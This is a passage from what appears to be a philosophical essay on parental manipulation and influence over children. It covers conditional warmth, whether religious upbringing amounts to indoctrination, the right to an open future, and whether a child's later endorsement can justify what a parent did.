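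Data from China also count against the idea that these methods are harmless there. Among 3,069 Chinese adolescents in *Examining the Roles of Parent–Child Gender Dyads* (2026), those who reported more psychological control had more depressive symptoms. But a study within one country can't show whether the link is weaker there than elsewhere, and an overall score may hide differences between methods. *Longitudinal Relationships Between Parental Psychological Control Dimensions and Adolescent Developmental Outcomes* (2026) therefore separates "relational induction", the use of guilt and shame that stress the family's sacrifices or reputation, from shaming by comparison with others. According to a summary on the medical site Omnicuris, another 2026 study found that Chinese mothers' relational induction sometimes caused distress indirectly, by frustrating the child's psychological needs. So guilt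 may be somewhat milder in Chinese families, but it still seems to do harm.

Culture can also affect whether an appeal to guilt is manipulation. If a family shares in a child's disgrace, "your grandmother will be ashamed" may be accurate information about how an act affects someone, and so closer to induction than to trickery. Culture makes less difference on the pressure account. A mother who stops speaking to her son until he changes his university course is penalising him for refusing, whether or not their community approves.

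### Isn't all warmth conditional?

Every parent is warmer to a child who has just shared her sweets than to one who has just bitten someone. If conditional warmth is manipulation, it seems that every loving parent is a manipulator. The questionnaires give this objection some force. One statement Assor and colleagues used is that the student's mother showed more affection or approval than usual when the student was helpful and considerate, which is what we would expect any mother to do.

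One answer is that parents can vary their approval of what a child does as long as their love for the child stays the same. Assor and colleagues say that parents may show disappointment if they make clear that it is about what the child did and that they still love the child. A five-year-old may find this distinction hard to follow, especially if she hears it in an angry voice. But she can learn it if the parent who told her off for biting still reads her a story at bedtime.

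The parent's purpose matters too. A mother who is too angry for a cuddle and needs ten minutes alone is showing what she feels. If she has calmed down but stays cold because her daughter hasn't apologised, she is using her affection to get an apology. A father who beams when his son scores a goal is not manipulating him, but he may be if he exaggerates his delight to keep the boy going to football practice.

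By this answer, most loving parents are not manipulating their children, but the children may still be affected. Haines and Schutte define conditional regard by what the child perceives, so a parent who loves a child unconditionally can still score highly on it. The boy may notice that his father is happiest after a win and conclude that he has to keep winning. His father has not manipulated him, unless recklessness is enough for manipulation, as Baron later held, and the father could see what the boy was concluding. The father can correct the impression by being just as affectionate after a loss.

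## May parents pass on their morals and their religion?

A father who says grace before dinner and smiles when his daughter joins in is passing on his religion partly through affection, whether or not he intends to. Parents also pass on their beliefs through stories, rules, rewards and threats, and these beliefs can shape a child's life far more than a habit like brushing teeth.

Imagine a couple who belong to a small, strict church and have a seven-year-old daughter. They take her to worship every Sunday, send her to the church's school and have her say grace with them at every meal. They tell her that people who abandon the faith go to hell, and they don't let her spend time with anyone outside the church. They believe everything they teach her. Most people would object to at least one of these practices, and many would call the whole upbringing indoctrination.

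### What is indoctrination?

Philosophers have tried to define indoctrination by its content, its method, the teacher's intention and its result.

If indoctrination is defined by its content, it means teaching a false or unjustified ideology. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Indoctrination* (2022) objects that reasonable people disagree about which ideologies those are, so the definition can't help them tell indoctrination from education. The couple, for example, think that their creed is true and that the secular school down the road teaches falsehoods.

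Definitions of indoctrination by its method are close to the bypassing account of manipulation. Under these definitions, people indoctrinate others when they get them to believe something without enabling them to assess it rationally, for example by penalising pupils who question whether God exists. But small children take it on trust both that the earth is round and that God made it, so teaching them either would count as indoctrination.

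On one definition, indoctrinating pupils means teaching them a belief with the intention that they keep it whatever evidence turns up later. A teacher who closes pupils' minds by accident does not count as indoctrinating them on this definition. The couple may not count either, because they could say they only want their daughter to know the truth.

The remaining approach looks at how the learner ends up holding the belief. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena argued in 2009 that indoctrination produces closed-minded believers, who are so attached to a belief being true that they can't or won't weigh contrary reasons fairly. *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022) attributes this closed-mindedness to teaching that includes a warning against seriously considering the alternatives. Telling a child "God made the world" includes no such warning unless the parent adds something like "and only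 wicked people ask whether he did." *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) points out that closed-mindedness often comes from a whole system of authorities rather than one teacher. The couple's daughter, for example, hears the same thing from her parents, school and minister.

Defining indoctrination by its result suits upbringing best, because it lets children take things on trust at first as long as they can question them later. The drawback is that parents can't see the result for years, though they can notice whether they are teaching a child that doubt is wicked.

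### Teaching what nobody knows

The British philosopher Michael Hand argued in *A Philosophical Objection to Faith Schools* (2003) that faith schools indoctrinate children. He reasoned that these schools teach children to believe religious claims, that nobody knows any religious claim to be true, and that teaching people to believe what nobody knows to be true is indoctrination. Hand admitted that this last premise was false as stated, but thought small changes would fix it.

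Hand (2024), in *Tillson on religious initiation*, explains the thinking behind that premise. A teacher can pass on a known truth by showing pupils the evidence for it. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, showing it won't reliably produce belief, so a teacher set on producing belief has to fall back on manipulation or psychological pressure.

Tillson replies that people can hold religious beliefs reasonably, so a teacher can aim to pass on reasonable ones. Hand answers that a reasonable believer has taken a personal step of faith, based on how much religious questions matter to her and how she interprets unclear evidence, and that nobody else can take that step for her. This answer works well against a teacher who is determined that the pupil will believe, but less well against one who explains why she finds the evidence persuasive and leaves the pupil to decide, as adults do when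 they argue about politics.

Callan and Arena's account suggests another reply. If indoctrination means ending up closed-minded, a child can learn an unproven belief and still hold it with an open mind, so Hand's premise is false however he repairs it. Short (2003), in *Faith schools and indoctrination*, doubts that faith schools set out to indoctrinate, that they could succeed in a secular society, and that anyone could tell whether the school was responsible. Harvey Siegel offered only friendly amendments to Hand's argument in *Faith, Knowledge and Indoctrination* (2004).

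Hand does not extend the objection to parents of young children. In their first few years, children reasonably believe whatever their parents tell them about things outside their own experience. Parents can therefore pass on a faith simply by stating it, without manipulation or pressure, until the child realises that nobody is an authority on religion. Hand also accepts, with some reservations, Terence McLaughlin's claim that sharing a view of the world helps to unite a family. Tillson would extend the ban to the home, because religions contradict one another and a child is quite likely to learn a false one. Hand thinks the chance of error alone does not outweigh the child's solidarity with her family.

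This exemption depends on what the parents think they know. A mother who agrees with Hand that nobody knows whether God exists, but lets her son assume that she knows, is relying on his mistake about her authority, which is manipulation on the trickery account. A mother who is certain that she knows is not tricking her son by Noggle's standard, so only the more reflective mother counts as manipulating her child. Either mother could avoid the problem by saying "this is what we believe, and other people believe other things".

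### Is a rule against cruelty different?

Hardly anyone objects when parents teach a three-year-old not to hurt the cat, even though the child is too young to follow an argument about it and the parents may rely heavily on disapproval. If it is wrong to teach children a religion before they can assess it, we need to explain why it isn't wrong to teach them morals that early.

One explanation is that we know cruelty is wrong. Hand and Tillson agree that schools should teach as true only what people know to be true, and a rule against cruelty plausibly meets that standard. The parents can also show the child the reason by pointing to the yowling cat. Philosophers disagree about what makes cruelty wrong, but far fewer people doubt that it is wrong than doubt any particular creed.

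Another explanation is that morality concerns how we treat others, while a creed mostly concerns how to live one's own life. Clayton (2013) argues in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* that people can run their own lives only if others restrain themselves, so nobody's claim to independence covers serious wrongs. In his example, Arthur doesn't believe he has a duty to save a drowning child. If pushing Arthur into the pond is the only way to save the child and would be only a small burden on him, his disbelief gives us no reason not to push him. Similarly, a grown woman can't complain that her parents taught her not to be cruel, because she was never entitled to be cruel, but she may have a complaint if they decided for her which god to worship.

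The difference is clear for cruelty to cats but less clear for eating meat. Political philosophers use the term "comprehensive view" for a religious or philosophical outlook on how to live that reasonable people disagree about, and they usually put veganism in this category. But a vegan who thinks farming is cruel to animals will regard "don't eat meat" as the same rule as "don't torment the cat". Religious parents may likewise say that blasphemy wrongs God. Someone has to judge which duties are beyond reasonable dispute, and people whose duties are left out won't accept that judgement. Clayton recognises part of this problem, and says that parents should give a child a reasonable sense of justice but shouldn't try to perfect it, for instance by teaching the child to favour one theory of fair shares over its rivals.

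The difference also concerns only what parents teach, not how they teach it. A parent who calls the three-year-old a nasty little girl for pulling the cat's tail is still shaming her, even though the rule against it is a good one.

### A right to an open future

Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Adults have rights that an infant cannot use yet, such as the right to choose a religion, but other people can violate these rights in advance. A two-month-old can't walk down the street, yet cutting off the baby's legs would violate the right to do so later. Feinberg said that these rights are held in trust for the child. Millum reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

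1. Adults' autonomy rights protect certain choices, which nobody else may make for them without a very strong reason.
2. Children who grow up to be autonomous will have these rights.
3. So nobody may make those choices for them when they are adults, without a very strong reason.
4. So nobody may make those choices for them now, without a very strong reason.

Millum accepts the first three steps but denies that the fourth follows. Suppose Amitabh refused to lend Bailu his pen yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow, but agrees today. Bailu may take the pen, because only today's decision counts. A small child has not yet made any autonomous decision about religion for her parents to respect. The example of the baby's legs is misleading because a baby already has a right not to be maimed, regardless of what happens later. The example also involves losing a capacity, which is worse than losing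 one option among many.

Feinberg sometimes wrote as if parents must keep open as many options as possible for their children. Millum tests this with a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. Its leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter at home, free and with no further obligations. If Graeme says no, she can never join, but it is hard to believe he has violated her rights.

Claudia Mills, who also holds a version of the trickery account, objects that parents can't avoid steering their children. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, she thinks parents encourage or discourage options more than they open or close them, and that which options look open depends on the observer's point of view. For example, an outsider sees that an Amish child is unlikely to become a doctor, while the child's parents see a choice between farming,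 blacksmithing and woodwork.

These objections defeat the demand for a maximally open future, but not the milder right to a reasonable range of options. Most writers who cite Feinberg want only the milder right, but Millum points out that Feinberg's argument doesn't establish that right either.

Millum's discussion of preferences bears most directly on manipulation. An adult's autonomy rights don't forbid others to change what she wants by argument or example, though hypnotising her without her consent would generally be wrong. A right held in trust for a child can't forbid more than the adult right does. So even if Feinberg's argument worked, it would forbid only some of the ways the couple might try to make their daughter love God. Their Sunday worship and mealtime prayers leave her able to choose another life later, but keeping her away from everyone else and frightening her about leaving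 could make that choice very difficult.

### Neutrality out of respect for the future adult

Clayton, a political theorist at the University of Warwick, argues by analogy with the state that parents should not try to make their children religious. People don't choose the state they are born into, and it forces them to do things, so many liberals conclude that it should not promote a religion some citizens reject. Children don't choose their parents either, and parents also force them to do things, so Clayton thinks parents should be neutral too.

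An obvious objection is that a state church overrides convictions that citizens already have, while a small child has none to override. Clayton replies that she will have convictions later and can then look back and reject what her parents did. His argument has three premises:

1. It is morally troubling if a grown child rejects having been enrolled in a religion, and parents have weighty reasons to avoid this.
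2. Parents know it might happen, because free people disagree about religion and nobody can predict what a particular child will come to believe.
3. Parents can raise a child adequately without enrolling her in a religion.

He concludes that parents have a weighty reason not to enrol a child. Enrolment includes baptising her, or encouraging her to pray or believe, when the aim is to make her a believer. The same applies to atheists who want to raise an atheist. Because the aim matters, two parents can do the same thing and only one of them may be doing wrong. For example, one father may serve meat for a balanced diet, while another serves it because he wants his children to become committed meat-eaters.

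In *Independence for Children*, Clayton (2025) holds that young children are entitled to an upbringing based on reasons they can later accept in the light of whatever religious or ethical values they come to hold. The couple's reasons for enrolling their daughter in their religion would be acceptable to her only if she came to share their faith. She may grow up devout and grateful, as plenty of children of religious parents do. On Clayton's argument, this would not show that her parents were right, because they could not know when they enrolled her that she would approve. He also thinks enrolment is wrong even if parents equip the child to leave the religion later.

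Neutral parents can disappoint a grown child too. A woman who finds God at thirty may wish her parents had taught her to pray. Clayton could say that at least they never made her serve an end she rejects, but she might answer that they left her without the most important thing in life. His argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that a neutral upbringing is adequate. McLaughlin and Callan worry that children need to grow up inside a religion, or something like it, to understand what commitment is. Clayton replies that they can learn this by growing up with a sense of justice. That seems right about commitment in general, though learning to be fair doesn't teach a child much about prayer.

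Clayton also compares young children to patients in a coma. A surgeon who could improve an unconscious patient's nose should wait until the patient can decide. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, objects that children are not asleep. They start asking "why?" at two or three, and may ask about the nature of God at four or five. Waiting leaves the patient's nose unchanged, but a child forms values in the meantime, with or without her parents' help.

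### Influence through a close relationship

In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift begin by asking why parents should bring up children at all, when the state could run good orphanages. They answer that a close, loving relationship with an adult who also has authority gives a child benefits that no institution could, and that parents also gain something they could not get elsewhere. They conclude that parents have the rights they need to make such a relationship work, and that these rights allow a good deal of influence over their children.

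In *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, Swift applies this to religion and takes a stricter view. Children learn to govern themselves partly by identifying with adults they love, and for this they need to know who those adults are. A mother who checked every remark for traces of her faith would seem distant and artificial. Parents may therefore let their religion show in family life, and may even introduce their child to it deliberately, knowing that this is likely to influence her. But parents have only as much authority as the child's needs require, and she doesn't need anyone to guide her towards a particular religion.

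In Swift's view, parents may share their religion with their child but may not try to make her adopt it. They may hope she will, and he thinks a parent who didn't hope for this would be failing to love her properly. Parents may take their daughter to church so that she knows what matters to them, but this doesn't justify weekly visits for many years. They may also have her try praying, much as someone who loves Beethoven may take a child to a concert and make her listen, but they may not make prayer part of her daily routine for long.

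Swift denies that parents have any right to a school that directs children towards a religion, even if it also teaches them to think for themselves. He wants school to supply what home lacks, including friends and teachers who live differently. A ban on directive religious schools would therefore not wrong parents. Where such schools exist, though, a parent may use one if all the other schools are dangerous or very bad.

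The hardest case for this view arises if the couple believe that their daughter will go to hell unless she accepts their faith. They can't put that belief out of their minds without holding back some of the love she needs. Swift thinks they wrong her by guiding her towards their faith but may deserve to be excused, unlike parents who see a child only as one more recruit.

Swift and Clayton both put great weight on the parent's motive, but a father taking his daughter to church may not know whether he wants her to understand him or to agree with him. Her experience that morning is the same in either case. His motive is likely to show later, when she says she is bored and wants to stay at home, because a father who only wanted her to know him has less reason to insist that she go.

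### Persuading without controlling

Hohl thinks Clayton and Swift both forbid too much. Trying to convince another adult of one's religion is normally fine, provided one doesn't coerce or manipulate them. Children can take some part in such a conversation, even if they aren't yet fully rational. So parents may try to convince a child too, as long as they try only to influence her beliefs and not to control them.

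Hohl gives five signs that parents are not trying to control the outcome, and treats each as a requirement. The parents encourage questions, tell the truth, don't penalise the child for disagreeing, don't tell her to act as if she agrees, and treat other views with respect. Some creeds require parents to break these rules, and Hohl thinks parents must not teach those creeds at all.

Hohl accepts some manipulation of small children. One of her examples is offering a toddler two sets of clothes to prevent a tantrum, which is almost exactly the coat question. She rules out setting a child's ends in life for her, but getting a child to wear a coat doesn't do that.

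One objection is that families don't pass on beliefs through seminar-style discussion. A child learns to say grace and goes to church with her parents, and may be a Christian before she has thought about it. Hohl agrees that this happens and considers such conditioning wrong, but thinks parents may celebrate Christmas with their children, since a festival need not be an attempt to make anyone believe.

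A more serious worry is that a child depends on her parents so much that even their gentle arguments may overwhelm her. Hohl's solution is to give other people real influence as well. Parents must ensure that their child spends a lot of time with adults who don't share their views, such as neighbours, relatives or godparents, and must encourage those adults to speak frankly. An atheist parent would have to let a Christian friend make the case for God. Parents may still keep away anyone whose views are harmful, such as an adult who recommends beating children.

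In *Enabling children to learn from religions whilst respecting their rights*, Gheaus (2024) goes further, proposing that believers introduce every child to several religions and that committed atheists present their views too. Children could visit places of worship and join in, but nobody could bribe them or appeal directly to their fear of death or sense of guilt. Gheaus grew up in Romania with something like this mixture, and thinks that a child can't understand a religion without some experience of its practice. She admits that music, scents and a roomful of people praying can sway children without giving them reasons, but thinks the risk is worth taking if no single group has a monopoly.

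Hohl's conditions are easier to apply than a test of motive, because parents and others can see whether a child gets to ask questions and meet people who disagree. But the conditions are also demanding. Few parents invite someone to argue against their religion in front of their children, and the rule against requiring outward agreement would change Sunday worship for many families that few people would call oppressive.

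### The freedom to hand on a faith

Many parents would reject all these restrictions. For a devout person, living by a faith includes bringing up children in it, so a rule against doing so restricts the parent's own religion. Swift notes that William Galston and Charles Fried each base parents' rights on parents' own freedom in roughly this way. Colin Macleod adds that passing on something of oneself is part of the value of being a parent. According to Hohl, Macleod concludes that parents may "provisionally privilege" their own values, as long as they don't shield their children from other influences or from criticism of those values.

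Other defenders appeal to the child's good. Tim Fowler argues that if parents don't guide their children, consumer culture will. This is a fair warning against parents staying neutral, but it doesn't justify teaching children whatever their parents believe. As Clayton points out, if the justification depends on what actually benefits a child, it doesn't cover parents who teach a harmful religion, even sincerely.

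Communities also have a stake, because a small religious group may die out if its children don't learn its language, songs and habits early, and then nobody's children will be able to join it. That would be a real loss, but it can't settle what a particular child owes the group. Swift asks why being a child's parent should make a difference to whether he may raise the child in his religion, since nobody thinks he may do so with another family's child. Parents can't answer this by appealing to their own religious freedom, because religious freedom is normally a freedom to direct one's own life.

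The case for parents' freedom is stronger as an argument about the law than about morality. Swift and Hohl both accept that a state could not police conversations at home without doing harm, so parents may be legally free to do things they ought not to do.

The best-known American case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers, two Old Order Amish and one from a related church, took their children out after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15, because they believed high school would draw the children away from their faith. A court fined each father five dollars. The US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on religious freedom grounds. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that another year or two of school would add little for children whom the Amish were already training for life in their community.

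Justice William Douglas wrote a partial dissent because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. He agreed with the result in the case of Frieda Yoder's father because Frieda, one of the three children, had testified that her own religious views were against going to high school. Nobody had asked the other two about their views, and Douglas thought the courts should hear from them, since a child might want to become a pianist or an astronaut and would have to break with the Amish to do it. The majority replied that the state was prosecuting the parents, not the children.

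Dailey and Rosenbury (2021), in *The New Parental Rights*, criticise American law for presuming that parents and children have the same interests. By contrast, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child treats freedom of religion as the child's own right, according to Law & Religion UK's *UN Special Rapporteur on children, parents and freedom of religion or belief* (2015). Parents have the right and duty to guide the child in using it, in keeping with the child's growing capacities.

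Douglas's proposal would protect a teenager who already disagrees with her parents, but it would do less for one who agrees with them because she has hardly met anyone who doesn't. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey would ask instead what she would choose if fully informed. But the fathers in *Yoder* were open about what they were doing and why, so the case is mainly about restricting a child's options, which a parent can do without manipulating her.

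### Which of the family's practices are manipulative?

The table applies each view to the couple and their daughter. "Parental freedom" here means the common view that parents may pass on a religion as long as the child grows up able to think for herself.

| Practice | Open future (moderate version) | Neutrality (Clayton) | Close relationship (Swift) | Influence without control (Hohl) | Parental freedom |
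|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly worship | Allowed | Wrong if the aim is to make her a believer | Some visits, but not every week for years | Allowed only if she may question it and need not profess belief | Allowed |
| Religious school | Allowed if the education is broad | Wrong if chosen to make her a believer | No right to a school that steers her | Wrong if the school aims to make her adopt the faith | Allowed |
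| Prayer at meals | Allowed | Wrong to have her pray in order to make her a believer | She may try it, but not daily for long | Parents may pray, but not drill her | Allowed |
| Threats of hell | Wrong if fear would stop her leaving | Wrong | Wrong, but perhaps excusable | Wrong | Wrong if they stop her thinking for herself |
| No outsiders | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Disputed |

Many of these objections have nothing to do with manipulation. The girl could complain that her parents took up all her Sundays, or sent her to a school that taught no biology, without claiming that anyone had tricked or pressured her.

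The worship and the prayers are the least manipulative of the five practices. Her parents hide nothing, and they think awe is the right response to God, so by Noggle's standard they aren't trying to give her a faulty emotion. The prayers could become manipulative if her parents turn cold whenever she stays silent during grace, because they would then be using their affection as pressure, as other parents do over school marks. The school becomes manipulative if her teachers present claims as settled when they know they are disputed, or make her afraid to ask about them.

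Her parents would say that telling her about hell is like telling her about traffic. They believe in the danger and would not impose the punishment themselves, so they see this as a warning, not a threat. By Noggle's standard they are not manipulating her. This seems too lenient, because a seven-year-old can see the cars but has no way to check whether hell exists, and fear may stop her from trying. On Renzo's account, the test for manipulation is whether someone interferes with a person's efforts to respond to reasons, and there is a good case that her parents do. The case is stronger if they tell her that doubt itself leads to hell, since she then can't examine the claim without running the risk it describes. If they don't believe in hell and mention it only to make her behave, they are making a false threat on almost any account.

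Parents who forbid visits to a violent neighbour are not manipulating anyone, but Hohl calls it manipulative when parents keep other people away in order to stop a child from adopting other values. This seems right. The child may reason well about everything she has heard and still reach the conclusion her parents planned, because they chose what she would hear. She knows about the rule, but its effect on her thinking is hard for her to notice. Even if her parents tell her that other people disagree with them, she won't know what those people would have said.

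## Can a child's later endorsement justify what a parent did?

Parents often defend what they do by saying that the child will thank them one day. The churchgoing couple might say this about Sunday worship. Suppose a mother makes her seven-year-old daughter practise the piano for half an hour every day, though the girl hates it and says so. At thirty, the daughter plays most evenings for pleasure and tells her mother that she was right to insist. Some philosophers have tried to develop a principle on which this later endorsement would show that the mother did nothing wrong.

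### From a wager to a principle

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested the idea in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*. He started from the standard justification for parental paternalism, that children lack capacities adults have, and then described a moral limit on parents' power. He wrote that parental paternalism is like "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. He called this future-oriented consent, because it concerns what the child will come to welcome rather than her present view.

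In that passage the child's immaturity justifies the restriction, and the expected recognition only limits it. Later writers have mostly treated the recognition as the justification itself. When the wager is only a limit, the mother may not impose anything whose point she can't expect her daughter to see one day. Treating it as a justification is much more permissive, because it lets her impose anything her daughter is likely to welcome.

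Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, noted that Dworkin had not developed his own suggestion, and built a full theory on it. A paternalistic act seems to violate a person's right not to be interfered with, and Carter held that the person's actual consent can remove this problem. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes three ways to give that consent. A person may consent beforehand, consent explicitly afterwards, or be disposed to consent once asked or told a relevant fact. For example, a girl whose father held her still for a measles injection may object until she reads what measles does.

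Chwang (2009) tried to revive this theory in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. Critics had attacked it so thoroughly that, according to him, philosophers had come to mention it only in passing. His 2003 dissertation, *The Duty Against Paternalism*, explains his interest in it. He thinks liberals should protect freedom rather than autonomy, and that even small children can be free. If we may intervene in someone's life only with her consent, and a small child can't give it yet, we need some way for her to give it later.

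### Why the idea appeals

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, rejects this reasoning but first explains its appeal. It matches what parents already do when they sign children up for piano lessons or serve them unfamiliar food, hoping the children will come to like both. It also makes parents consider the child's own attitudes rather than a benefit they have chosen for her. This helps when people disagree about what is good for a child. Most people agree that braces are worth the trouble, but they can reasonably disagree about whether a particular child should go to school or learn at home.

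The idea also suits decisions that change what a child values. The mother knows how it feels to play well, but her daughter doesn't, so describing the pleasure is unlikely to persuade her. If the girl has reason to trust her mother's sense of what she will come to value, "you'll be glad I made you" gives her at least some evidence that she will be glad. Sometimes the parent lacks the experience. Hearing parents can't know what it is like to grow up deaf, but they can ask deaf adults how they feel about the choices their own parents made.

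Howard's last point is that the principle tests whether a decision is a permissible way to treat the child, not whether it is the best one. She imagines a deaf single mother who thinks her deaf son might benefit most from cochlear implants, which help deaf people perceive speech. Experts advise bringing up a child with implants in spoken language, but this mother has good reasons to use only sign language at home. If she can expect her son to endorse growing up without implants, she may decide against them without showing that this is best for him. This standard is realistic, since parents also have jobs and other people to look after.

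### What "you'll thank me later" can mean

When the daughter thanks her mother at thirty, she could be expressing several different attitudes.

| Attitude | What she might say | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I'm so glad I can play." | Often only the result |
| Acceptance | "It wasn't ideal, but I can live with it." | The result |
| Subsequent consent | "I don't mind that you made me." | Her complaint against her mother |
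| Later endorsement | "You were right to make me." | The decision itself |

Chwang points out that gratitude involves wanting the thing to have happened, but consent does not. A person can agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while still preferring another. Chwang once gave subsequent consent to a graduate student who had cited a draft of his paper and only then asked permission. He had not wanted the student to cite it, but he did not mind. By "not minding" he means giving up any claim to compensation and any right to press charges.

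People can also be glad of something without consenting to it. In a 1986 book, Van De Veer imagined thugs knocking out a traveller, who therefore misses a plane that explodes, killing everyone on board. Van De Veer used the case to argue against subsequent consent as a justification, since the traveller's relief doesn't justify the attack. Chwang replies that the case counts only against gratitude as a justification. The traveller can be delighted to be alive and still demand compensation from the thugs, and someone who demands compensation has not consented.

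In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak makes a similar point about a man whose wife leaves him for someone else. He later marries a woman he loves more and decides that his first wife did him a favour. If the division of property from the first marriage depended on whether he had consented to the separation, his first wife could not cite his present happiness as proof that he had.

Howard's own example shows that a child can be happy with a result without endorsing the decision that led to it. A parent takes a child's modest college fund, plays the slot machines and quadruples the money. The child may happily spend it and still think the decision was terrible. The parent could not have known the machine would pay out, just as the thugs did not know the plane would explode. It would be strange if good luck could make the decision a good one.

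A person can also consent to what a parent did without endorsing it, or endorse it without consenting. A woman may think her father was wrong to read her diary when she was twelve, but no longer mind. She may also think her mother was right to move the family abroad for work, and still mind losing her friends. Howard prefers to ask about endorsement, partly because it is doubtful whether anyone can consent to what has already happened.

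### Can consent reach backwards?

The philosopher Peter Gardner raised that doubt in 1983, observing that consent, like permission, concerns the present or the future. Van De Veer put it in terms of rights. If people have a right until they give it up, the woman of thirty would somehow have to cancel a right she held at seven, which he called "surpassingly mysterious".

Chwang answers this objection, like the others, by comparing subsequent consent with prior consent, which everyone agrees can make an act permissible. If an objection applies equally to both, it can't be a reason to reject only one of them. He argues that the important part of prior consent is the attitude of not minding, and that there is nothing mysterious about having this attitude afterwards. He adds that a future event can affect what someone may do now. For example, a bank can lend a person money today because the borrower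 will pay it back later.

This shows that subsequent consent is a coherent attitude, but not that it has the same effect as prior consent. A creditor who cancels a debt gives up a claim to the money, but the debtor owed it until then. Similarly, if the daughter drops her complaint at thirty, it doesn't follow that she never had one. Chwang suggests that subsequent consent may be a kind of forgiveness, though he isn't sure. If it is, the problem gets worse, because people normally forgive only what they think was wrong.

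Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, describes a man who needs surgery on his broken nose and tells the surgeon he does not want any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does some anyway, and the man loves his new nose. Chwang could dismiss this as mere gratitude. But in Sun's second version, the man wakes up upset and stops minding only after a few years. Sun argues that, on Chwang's view, the surgeon did nothing wrong, which is very hard to believe.

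Chwang could reply that a patient's refusal of surgery at the time can outweigh consent given before or after, as he grants is true of sex. A seven-year-old's refusal to practise the piano plausibly carries less weight than the patient's refusal, because she understands much less about what she is refusing. But then the lessons are permissible because she is immature, as Dworkin originally said, and her later consent adds little.

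### What if the child dies first?

Van De Veer notes that a child may be killed by lightning or, more realistically, by a car before she can consent to anything. He finds it odd that whether an act is permissible should depend on an accident years later.

Chwang replies that this objection uses a double standard, because it judges later consent by what actually happens and prior consent by what the person acting could reasonably expect. If we judge both by what actually happens, chance can also defeat prior consent, as when someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed to an operation she has really refused. If we judge both by reasonable expectations, the surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did a parent who reasonably expected consent that never came. Chwang admits that later consent may be riskier in practice, but thinks we can sometimes predict it well. He mentions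 John Stuart Mill's example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Anyone who pulls him back can be fairly sure that he won't mind.

Chwang is right about the double standard, but his reply has a drawback. He accepts that if expectations are what matter, the parent's authority comes from being justified in expecting the child's later consent, not from the consent itself. When a child dies at eight, her parents can say at most that she would have consented if she had lived. This appeals to hypothetical consent, which Chwang considers less reputable and had hoped to replace with actual later consent.

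### What if she changes her mind again?

The daughter might thank her mother at thirty but resent the lessons at forty-five, when she decides they deprived her of a normal childhood. Tziporah Kasachkoff asked in 1994 whether there is any limit to how often a person's changes of mind can alter our judgment of what someone did to her.

Chwang replies that people also waver before an act. A patient may change her mind about an operation several times, and he points out that her last answer shouldn't always count, since she could have refused while sober yesterday and agreed while drunk a moment ago. Joel Feinberg proposed that the most voluntary decision should count. Chwang finds this reasonable, but he imagines a creature that is lucid for only five minutes of its life and uses them to forbid itself ever to wear its favourite red hat again. He isn't sure that this decision should settle the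 matter, and he leaves the puzzle unsolved for consent given before an act as well as after it.

The comparison with surgery is weaker on timing than on chance. An operation happens on a particular date, and in most cases it works well to let a sober adult's refusal at the time override an earlier yes. No similar rule settles which of a child's later views about her upbringing should count. Chwang suggests that the counterpart of the last moment before an act is the first moment after it. With piano lessons, that would mean asking a seven-year-old right after a lesson. If we wait until she is an adult, we need a reason to prefer her view at thirty to her view at forty-five. We could prefer whichever view rests on better information and clearer thinking, but a parent can't know in advance which one that will be.

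### Does memory make her too forgiving?

Gardner described two ways in which adults may judge their childhoods too kindly. One is nostalgia, which removes the unpleasant parts from memory. The other is what he called the dismissive effect, in which adults who think children's suffering hardly matters apply that view to their own childhoods. The daughter may have forgotten how often she cried at the piano, or she may remember it and think it unimportant.

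Chwang replies that people can be just as unrealistic about the future. A patient may agree to an operation because she hasn't thought about the bad parts, or because pain next month seems unimportant today. The problem, he says, is poorly informed consent, and we should disregard such consent whether it is given before or after the fact. He sees no reason to think people make such mistakes more often when they look back.

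This answers the worry about nostalgia, at least in principle, though psychologists would have to establish how often adults misremember their childhoods. The dismissive effect is harder to answer because it doesn't have to involve a factual mistake. A patient who makes light of the pain of next month's operation will have to feel that pain herself, and she can usually call the operation off if she finds she was wrong. By contrast, a woman of thirty who makes light of her misery at seven risks nothing by doing so, and her seven-year-old self can't object.

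This difference in control also limits Chwang's whole strategy. Prior consent matters largely because it gives the person affected a say in whether the act happens. Subsequent consent gives her no say, since the parent has already acted. So even if the two kinds of consent share all their weaknesses, subsequent consent lacks this strength.

### Actual or predicted endorsement?

Carter's theory depends on what the grown child actually thinks, or would think if asked. The mother at the piano can't use this standard, because her daughter's judgment is more than twenty years away. Husak illustrates the problem with Billy, a four-year-old who skips his vegetables and eats only ice cream. His father decides to withhold the ice cream until Billy eats the vegetables. It would be useless to tell the father that he will find out when Billy grows up whether this was permissible.

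Actual endorsement also gives the wrong answer in some cases. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, we did not act wrongly in pulling the man back from the unsafe bridge even if he condemns us for it, though his condemnation may make it wrong to stop him a second time. Howard therefore states the principle in terms of prediction. A parent may make a decision for a child if the parent can predict that she will later endorse it reasonably and with adequate knowledge of her situation. On this principle, a parent who had good grounds for the prediction did not wrong the child even if she grows up resentful, and a lucky win does not justify what the gambling parent did.

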